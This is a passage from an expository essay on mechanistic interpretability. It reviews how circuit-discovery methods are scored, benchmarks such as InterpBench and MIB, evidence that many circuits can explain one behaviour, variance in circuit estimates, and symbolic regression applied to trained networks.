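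Conmy and colleagues graded algorithms that used resampling against the correct circuit for zeros, and the algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the correct circuit for resampling, all three recovered it perfectly. Similarly, someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the decision to output a name at all should use zeros, while someone who takes that decision for granted should use averages.

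This defence doesn't cover choices that have nothing to do with how the network works, such as the order of averaging and dividing, or the number of sentences that go into the average activations. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as more sentences were used.

Differences in method can also prolong disagreements. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods made them impossible to compare. Barez and colleagues were still proposing a common framework for evaluating such claims in their 2026 survey.

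### When the worse circuit wins

A score that varies with the method could still be useful if it usually ranked circuits in the right order. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 tasks. For four of them, including IOI, researchers had already published circuits in ordinary language models. The other ten used small networks trained to contain a known circuit.

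The study gave each circuit S two scores:

- F(S), its faithfulness, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts. The researchers calculated it separately for resampling, averages and zeros.
- Q(S), its held-out agreement, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit's top choice matches the model's, including the model's mistakes. They always used resampling here. (For the date-range task, they counted valid answers instead.)

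The comparison included only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would tend to do better anyway. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F.

They first edited the reference circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits in the four language-model tasks. No search algorithm had produced these circuits, so the errors came from the scoring alone.

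They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method had found. For the language-model tasks, the results were:

| Method | Misranked with resampling | Average loss in Q when misranked | Misranked with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% |

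Choosing at random would misrank at most about half of the pairs, so with zeros the score was only a little better than chance. With resampling, scoring by logits or probabilities instead of KL divergence gave similar misranking rates, 16.4% and 17.6% respectively over all four methods.

The losses with resampling are small, and some of the errors are probably due to chance. The researchers ran each test prompt three times with different replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. When two circuits are about equally good, their order can easily differ between two samples of 100 prompts. The scores also measure different things, since the KL divergence depends on all the probabilities and Q depends only on the top answer. The larger errors are harder to explain this way. Among the edited language-model circuits, 333 of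 the 2,879 misrankings with resampling led to a loss of at least five points.

Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacement signals caused the misrankings. The components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and ablation changes that input, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the misranking appeared in both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some selection gave the circuit with the higher Q the better faithfulness score, and did so on the held-out prompts too. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the excluded inputs to a single component, was enough.

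This is good evidence that replacement signals can determine which circuit scores best. It would be stronger if we also knew how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one, since 50 attempts could produce a success by chance. Geng and colleagues also note that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit cannot compute itself, so restoration isn't a better way to score circuits.

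The standard for "better" is uncertain because Q also relies on ablation. Q measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers when the rest of the network receives signals from other prompts. This probably explains part of the gap between resampling and zeros in the table, because when F uses resampling, both scores test the circuit under similar conditions. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the real mechanism. They have shown that two proxies often give conflicting results, but not how often faithfulness scores the wrong mechanism higher.

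### Networks with a known circuit

To check whether a method finds the right mechanism, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. They can then grade the method by precision and recall, as they would grade support recovery in sparse regression. Precision is the share of returned connections that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's connections that the method returned.

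Both depend on how many connections the method keeps, so benchmarks often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true connection gets a higher importance score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Tracr networks have a known circuit, but most of their weights are zero, and they look nothing like trained networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out chosen circuits. They assigned each step of a simple program to a component of the transformer, then trained the network to meet three requirements:

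- The network gives the right answer in a normal run.
- If an assigned component receives its activation from another input, and the same step of the program receives its value from that input, the network and the program still give the same answer.
- Replacing the activation of any unassigned component in this way doesn't change the answer.

An earlier version of the method lacked the third requirement, and components outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

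On the 16 main networks, ACDC had the best AUROC overall, with EAP-IG statistically tied and Edge-SP close behind, while plain EAP did poorly. ACDC also did clearly better than a version of subnetwork probing that works on whole components. Conmy and colleagues had found those two about equally good when scored against mostly human-found circuits.

Geng and colleagues found that the circuits from EAP-IG had a higher average Q than the built-in circuit on nine of their ten InterpBench networks, and tied with it on the tenth. On one network, the averages were 100% for EAP-IG and 97.8% for the built-in circuit. We therefore can't use agreement with the model's answers to judge which circuit is closer to the true one.

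One likely reason is that the built-in circuits included many connections that contributed little. InterpBench specifies which components are in a circuit. To express this as connections without changing the output, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of those components. In one network, this increased the list from 30 connections to 587. EAP-IG could also keep 587, but it could select the most useful ones. So even when researchers build the circuit themselves, the reference circuit used for scoring depends on whether they specify it as components or connections.

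### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined one known-circuit network with four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For the ordinary models, nobody knows the true circuit, so the benchmark uses faithfulness on this scale:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

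Here m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated network gets 0, and one that matches the full network gets 1.

To avoid depending on one circuit size, MIB scores a series of circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. If C_k contains a share k of them, the two main measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

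CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR rewards circuits for doing the task well, even when they outperform the model, so it favours leaving out negative heads. CMD is zero when circuits of every size match the model, so it suits researchers who want to explain what the model does.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from a competition based on MIB. For four standard methods and a random baseline, they include:

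| Method and ablation | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | IOI in GPT-2: CMD (lower is better) | IOI in Qwen-2.5: CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, other prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, other prompt | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG on activations, other prompt | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

One method does best or ties for best in every column, but the order of the others changes. EAP with averages was second best at finding the known circuit but by far the worst of the four on GPT-2. EAP-IG on inputs came last on the known circuit but close to first on the ordinary models. The benchmark calculated CMD with activations from other prompts, which favors methods that search with the same kind of ablation. One network with a known circuit is also too little evidence for a firm ranking. Still,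 the table gives no reason to assume that a method with a good CMD is also good at finding the true circuit.

Even the best AUROC, 0.81, is far from support recovery. In a network with 1,000 connections, 20 of them in the circuit, each of those 20 might score higher than exactly 81% of the other 980. A cutoff low enough to include all 20 would then also include about 186 connections outside the circuit, giving a precision of about 10%.

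The competition entries improved the scores on ordinary models a little. One entry recalculated each connection's importance on random resamples of the prompts and dropped connections whose effect changed sign, much as ensemble SINDy drops terms that rarely reappear. It reached a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Qwen-2.5 for IOI, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 it did worse than plain EAP, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. Another entry, which averaged the importance scores from four methods, had the best CPR for IOI on GPT-2, 2.43. Across the different sizes, its circuits therefore preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the model did, so they are effective at the task but describe the model poorly. Arad and colleagues give no AUROC for any of the new entries, so these results don't show whether the methods are also better at finding a known circuit.

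### Do the test networks resemble ordinary ones?

InterpBench networks are more realistic than Tracr's. Gupta and colleagues compared the weights in one layer and found that InterpBench's distribution was close to that of an ordinarily trained network. When they removed the components that ACDC rejected, the effect on accuracy was also closer to the effect in an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's was.

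But the networks are tiny, and each performs a single task, while a language model runs many computations through the same components. The training also discourages some of the features that make real circuits hard to find, such as backup heads, which would break the second training requirement by compensating for a swapped component. And some components outside the built-in circuits have an effect when Gupta and colleagues replace their activations with zeros, though none do when the replacements are averages. They consider zeros unreliable but accept that the circuits may not be "entirely true".

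They argue that a method that can't find the circuit in such simple networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models either. This is plausible, but their own results suggest an exception. Plain EAP did badly on these networks, possibly because their slopes are unusually small, and the slopes may be small because the researchers trained the networks until they passed every swap test. On the ordinary models in MIB, EAP often found circuits that matched the model closely. Success on the test networks is also limited evidence, since a method that can handle one small task per network may not handle hundreds at once.

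### Human-found circuits as an answer key

Circuits that researchers found by hand come from real language models, but nobody knows whether they are correct. Conmy and colleagues used them as the answer key for grading ACDC, and warned that they probably include unnecessary connections and leave out important ones. The IOI circuit, which has 1,041 connections in their version, failed the hardest completeness test that its discoverers ran. If an algorithm finds a real connection that the researchers missed, this grading method counts it as an error.

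Some published circuits also do poorly on simpler tests. When Geng and colleagues ran the published circuit for completing Python documentation, its answers matched the model's only 34% of the time. Three of the four search methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average. A search method could therefore get a lower score for disagreeing with a circuit that explains little of what the model does.

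A newer problem is that language models' training data includes descriptions of these circuits. Researchers have started to use the models as agents that run interpretability experiments. A well-known circuit is a poor test of such an agent because a correct answer may come from memory, as with the Feynman formulas in symbolic regression. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the IOI circuit's "canonical heads" as reported in earlier work. The answer wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing agents on behaviours that nobody has analysed yet, or on newly trained networks whose built-in circuits they haven't published.

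## Do the tests single out one circuit?

Many different circuits may pass the same test. When several models fit a machine's behavior, an engineer can often vary the inputs until only one still fits. Interpretability researchers can also change a network's internal signals, which ought to rule out more candidates. If the network is very small, they can list every possible circuit and count how many pass.

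### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks trained on logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried two strategies:

- Find the circuit, then interpret it. The researcher looks for a subgraph that gives the same answers as the network, and then works out which logical operation each neuron performs.
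- Propose an algorithm, then locate it. The researcher starts from a formula such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values.

The second strategy relies on a score called interchange intervention accuracy. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain neuron carries the value of "A and B". The test goes like this:

1. Run the network on a source input, say A = 1 and B = 1, and record the neuron's activation.
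2. Run the network on a base input, say A = 0 and B = 1, but overwrite the neuron with the recorded activation.
3. Make the same swap in the formula. "A and B" becomes 1 while "A or B" stays 1, so the output changes from 1 to 0.
4. Check whether the network's output also changes to 0.

For N possible inputs, the score is the share of all base–source pairs on which the network and the formula agree:

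IIA = (1/N²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[network output = formula output]

XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs, and a hypothesis that passes all of them scores 1.

One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. With the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate formulas and found 159 places in the network where one or the other scored a perfect 1. Both formulas had at least one such place.

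The counts rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the counts, probably because it left less spare capacity, but the decline stopped being significant beyond four functions. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in the last few layers alone.

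Choosing the sparsest circuit did not resolve the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. A single circuit can also have many interpretations. In a second XOR network, one of the sparsest circuits had 24.

Some of those 24 are less different than the count suggests. In one, the output neuron computes "not x", where x is the value of a neuron in the layer before. In another, it computes "y and not x", where y is the value of the neighbouring neuron. No input ever makes x and y both 0, so the two rules always agree in normal operation:

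| State of the network | x | y | "not x" | "y and not x" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only by intervention | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An interchange intervention can produce the last row by running the network on A = 1 and B = 1 and overwriting x with its activation from an input where A and B differ. The output neuron is then either above or below its threshold, so at least one of the two rules fails. The first strategy tests interpretations only on ordinary inputs, so it never makes this check, and this weak test accounts for part of its enormous count.

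The stronger test also left more than one answer. In the same network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR matched at least one location perfectly. One of the four, "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", only rewrites the usual formula, so some readers might count fewer than four algorithms. But fewer than 2% of the networks in the main experiments had exactly one perfect match between a formula and a location.

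### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for a second one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform the IOI task with every other connection set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first result. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always scored the right name above the wrong one. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would. Across 20 runs of the search, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

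Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task, all active during normal operation, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit may depend on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the network may interfere with it. Either way, it isn't an independent mechanism that keeps working when the first is removed.

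The search may also create some of these circuits. A program that can choose freely among some 32,000 connections has almost as much freedom as one that trains a new network, so it may assemble a solution that the original network never used. The most extreme circuit has just three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It ranks the right name higher 86.7% of the time.

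This tiny circuit can't follow the procedure that Wang and colleagues described, because the head receives no information about which words to attend to and so averages over all of them. Wang and colleagues classified head 10.7 as a "negative" head, meaning that it lowers the score of the names it attends to. John occurs twice in the prompt and Mary once, so the average probably lowers John's score more, which leaves Mary with the higher score. If that is right, the circuit relies on a head that lowers the right answer's score in the intact model.

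Circuits were more alike when the search had a stricter target. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first rewarded only the correct choice of name, and the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6%. When the circuits instead had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. They think the second target makes circuits look more stable than they are, because it keeps connections that have little to do with the task. But it is also a stricter test of whether a circuit does what the model does, so one would expect fewer circuits to pass it.

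### How many neurons does it take?

In Cammarata's essay on neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but removing a group of 18 neurons makes it answer "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers has little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

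The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz recorded the neurons' activations while the model answered the first step alone ("Simba") and copied them into its run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, across three models, this made the model favour the answer to the first step. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did. In 21 of the 28 cases, four neurons or fewer were enough. In 17 of them, two groups that shared no neurons could each change the answer.

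Two separate groups of neurons may be parts of the same mechanism. In these models, patching several neurons had roughly the sum of their individual effects. Suppose the model's score for Scar is 2.2 higher than its score for Simba, and patching any one of the 12 neurons reduces this lead by 0.5. Patching any five neurons will then change the answer, and 12 neurons are enough for two separate groups of five. If the lead is 4.2, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine overlap. Consistent with this, Yavuz found separate groups in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead, although Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the data. Whether a group appears to be unique can therefore depend on the model's confidence as well as on how it computes the answer.

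Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without containing information relevant to the question. In a quiz about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's performance depended on this constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal contained information about specific capitals.

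### Fifteen thousand ways to run one analysis

Two researchers who study the same behaviour in the same model can find different circuits because they made different reasonable choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this would change their conclusions. Mahale's motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second analyst would have written the opposite.

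Mahale searched for circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. They varied the search objective, the type of ablation, the source of replacement signals, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components. More than half of the combinations returned no circuit that met the threshold, which left 7,561 statements to compare.

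| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs of analyses with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| The metric | 59% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27% |

The two most common statements contradict each other. In 41% of the analyses, the statement was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. In 28%, it was that the behaviour depends on few components, mainly in late layers. Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which the threshold determines indirectly. Under the conditions in the last row, random circuits would have given different statements in 38% of pairs, compared with 27% for the circuits found, so the searches find something real. But the 27% is an average that includes the largest circuits, which all led to the same statement.

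*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* seems to suggest the opposite. It tested five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, with an additional mixed condition. The algorithm ACDC found 75 circuits, 15 for each model.

Circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, depending on the model. Repeating the search within a single band gave overlaps only slightly higher, at 39% to 80%, so the differences between bands are weak evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words. The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. When the researchers added the connections found in only one band to those shared by all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that band.

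No single set of connections was essential. In the largest model, the connections found under all five conditions retained only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while those found under at least three retained about 99%. The researchers think the model has several interchangeable routes, and small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

They also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. This is weak evidence for any one circuit, because almost any mechanism would pass such a test. They report the layer where the swap worked best, usually near the end of the network, where the state probably already contains the finished answer.

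A control experiment makes the main result more convincing by showing that the method can detect different mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the first token. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

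Mahale argues that the circuits in the GPT-2 grid really do behave differently. For each pair of circuits, Mahale compared which prompts they got right, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, barely more than the roughly 59.7% expected by chance (κ = 0.015). If they were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, we would expect them to fail on the same prompts.

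This argument is weak for both the smallest and the largest circuits. A third of the circuits have only ten connections, and these chose the right name about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Their disagreement is weak evidence about how GPT-2 does the task, because they don't do the task themselves. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so κ depends on whether their few mistakes fall on the same prompts. They could easily fall on different ones just because the analyses used different replacement signals.

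The two studies are therefore compatible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied only the words and compared circuits that had retained most of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and included circuits that had lost the behaviour. The studies also address different questions. Two circuits can perform the same computation through different layers, so a statement about layers will change even though the computation doesn't. Similarly, changing coordinates changes the terms of an equation but not the motion it describes.

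### Circuits as estimates

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Let S(e, x, x′) be the change in the model's output on prompt x when connection e carries its signal from another prompt, x′. The quantity of interest is the average over all the prompts that the explanation should cover:

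μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)]

Researchers estimate μ_e from a limited number of prompts and keep the connections with the largest estimates.

In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a typical connection varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average would be about 5% of the mean. Even this small an error matters, because a circuit depends on a cut-off, and many connections may score within a few percent of it and so enter or leave the circuit by chance. The problem is worse with EAP, the fast approximation from the previous section, because the standard deviation of its scores often exceeds their mean.

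The researchers drew 100 random resamples of the prompts and searched for a circuit with each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the overlap exceeds 0.8. Changing the method had even larger effects. In one Llama model, two variants of EAP returned IOI circuits with almost no overlap. But these circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the comparison mostly shows that bad circuits differ from one another.

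Better scoring can reduce some of this variance. EAP-IG multiplies a signal's total change by its average slope over a series of steps. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) multiply the slope at each step by the change during that step and add the results. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, while the slope is 2. In the second step it stays at 1, and the slope is 0. The signal has raised the output by 2, which matches the new method's score of 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, while EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1. In tests on four models, the circuits that the new method found from different samples of prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as those found by EAP-IG.

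More data and better scores won't remove every difference between circuits. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task. GPT-2's circuits formed two groups, depending on the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. But this evidence mostly concerns which connections the circuits contain, and the copying task showed that different connections can do the same work. To establish that GPT-2 uses different mechanisms for the two templates, researchers would have to test systematically whether a circuit from one template works on the other.

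Low variance doesn't make a circuit unique. A search that always breaks ties in the same way will return the same circuit every time, even if a hundred others are just as good. Resampling has the same limit in sparse regression, where a decoy term can appear in nearly every fit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that instability could come from several valid circuits or from noise, so it doesn't prove that several exist.

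The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or minimal. It suggests a measure, similar to R² in regression, of how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains. It also recommends corrections for multiple testing. A researcher who tests 10,000 neurons at the 5% level should expect about 500 false positives if none of the neurons matters.

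### Does it matter which circuit is right?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They point to a dispute over a method that searches for the direction in which a network stores a variable. Critics warned that intervening on such a direction can activate normally dormant pathways, so that the explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders answered, among other things, that the explanation still allowed accurate prediction and control.

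The pragmatic view also has a precedent in physics. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but yield the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Rival circuits, however, can give the same output on every ordinary input but different outputs after an intervention, as "not x" and "y and not x" did.

How much this matters depends on the kind of control. Any sufficient group of neurons will do for making a model say "Simba". But a researcher who wants to make sure that a model can no longer do something dangerous would need to know every sufficient circuit, or at least a part that they all require, because disabling one circuit may leave another that still works. The pragmatic reply is therefore convincing for steering a model but much less so for guaranteeing that a behaviour is gone.

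Another reply is that researchers should look for an equivalence class, a set of circuits that count as the same explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that discovery algorithms draw their results from such a class and recommends repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tries to define the class precisely. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its test, called Congruity, compares two models without first working out what either of them does:

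1. Make a variant of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same.
2. Check whether the first model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the second model. Do the same check for the second model.
3. Repeat this n times and count the checks, s, in which a model was at least as close to its own variant.

The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If the models work differently, each is always closer to its own variant, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If they work the same way, each check is like a coin toss, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1.

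The researchers calibrated Congruity on six known procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that used the same procedure scored high. Four of the procedures sort the list first, and pairs of networks that used different sorting procedures averaged 0.43. Pairs that combined a sorting procedure with a counting procedure averaged 0.01, so the score reflects degrees of similarity. On the IOI task, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 across the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But models in one family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use.

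Congruity doesn't avoid the original problem, because someone has to choose a circuit before making the variants. If that choice is wrong, the variants may change the mechanism they are supposed to preserve.

### Interventions that separate the rivals

An intervention can separate two explanations only if they predict different results for it. In the XOR example, ordinary inputs produced three of the four possible combinations of x and y, and the rival explanations disagreed only on the fourth. Tests of a circuit therefore need a counterpart of persistent excitation, meaning that the signals must vary independently enough to reveal every difference that matters.

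The right intervention depends on which rival explanation researchers want to test. To find out whether two circuits are separate mechanisms, they can disable one and see whether the other still works. To find out whether circuits from different prompts do the same job, they can run each on the other's prompts. To tell whether a signal is about Paris or is the same for every question, they can replace it with its value from a question about another city, rather than set it to zero, which would disrupt either kind of signal.

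The circuit found can also depend on the strength of the intervention. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard created replacement signals by adding random noise to the input, and varied the noise's amplitude from 0.01 to 5. The circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them was most erratic around 0.2. They recommend reporting results over a range of strengths, because a circuit that appears at only one setting may be an artefact of that setting.

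Stronger interventions aren't always better, because they can push a network into states it never reaches on its own. For example, x and y are never both 0 when the XOR network runs normally. Someone who only wants to know how the network handles its four inputs can treat the two rules as one explanation, but someone who plans to edit the neuron behind x needs to know which rule is right.

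## What happens when equations are extracted from trained networks?

Researchers can apply symbolic regression to a trained network, or to part of one, just as they can to a pendulum. The resulting formula can be a claim about the system that produced the training data or about the computation inside the network. Suppose a network trained on small swings of a pendulum has learned x − x³/6 where the true law has sin x. A formula with x − x³/6 is then right about the network but wrong about the pendulum, and the reverse is true of a formula with sin x.

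### Force laws from a graph network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles that attract or repel one another. They used graph networks, which have a structure similar to Newtonian mechanics. A message function takes a pair of particles and returns a list of numbers, called the message. The network adds up all the messages for one particle, and a node function turns the total into an acceleration. After training, the researchers recorded the message function's inputs and outputs and ran symbolic regression on them.

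Fitting the two functions separately makes the search much smaller. If each could be any of a billion formulas, a joint search would have to cover 10¹⁸ combinations, while two separate searches would cover two billion formulas in total.

Nobody tells the network that messages should be forces, but a short argument shows why they might be. Let f₁ and f₂ be the forces from two neighbours, e₁ and e₂ the messages and N the node function, and ignore mass. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, then N(e₁) = f₁, N(e₂) = f₂ and

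N(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = N(e₁) + N(e₂)

so N is linear. If a message also has as many numbers as the force has components, we can invert N, and the messages are the forces in other coordinates. With 100 numbers per message the argument fails, because many different messages lead to the same acceleration.

The experiments mostly agreed with this. For springs in two dimensions, a network with 100-number messages had a test error of 0.047, and one trained with a lasso-style penalty on its messages had an error of 0.045. Cranmer and colleagues then tried to express the most variable message components as combinations of the true force components. The R² was 0.03 for the unpenalised network and 1.00 for the penalised one, so two networks that predicted almost equally well differed completely in how readable they were. From the penalised network, symbolic regression recovered

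message ≈ 1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the displacements between the particles and r is their distance. Apart from small errors, this is the force of a spring with a natural length of 1, measured along one tilted axis.

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turned the procedure into free software and repeated the test on four force laws. Networks limited to two-number messages gave the right form for all eight messages, although the researchers accepted some formulas that lacked Δx or Δy. Networks with 100-number messages gave the right form for only four, even though they predicted accelerations slightly better for two of the laws.

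In two of the laws, the force should be proportional to both masses, but the formulas lacked the mass of the particle receiving the message. Tan and colleagues explain that the message function can compute accelerations directly, so the node function only has to pass on their total. The predictions are the same either way, so we need the internal formula to find out how the network divides the computation between the two functions.

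Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. In a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, they predicted how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. Their formula was

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where δᵢ is the excess density, the Ms are masses, rᵢⱼ is the distance between halos i and j, and the Cs are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. The researchers then withheld the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings, repeated the procedure and got the same formula with new constants:

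| | Error on training halos | Error on withheld halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula extrapolated much better than the network, which is good evidence that it is closer to the truth about halos. It also means that the formula can't be an accurate description of the network. On the withheld halos, the network's average error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089, so their predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average. Cranmer and colleagues had refitted the constants to the simulation after extracting the formula. That makes sense for cosmology, but auditing the network would require a formula that reproduces its mistakes.

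### An orbit model without a law of gravity

The graph network's design favoured messages that behave like forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary transformer, which has no such structure. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using about 9,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression to find an equation for these predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance between them.

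Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Vafa and colleagues ran the regression on five samples of test data and got five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

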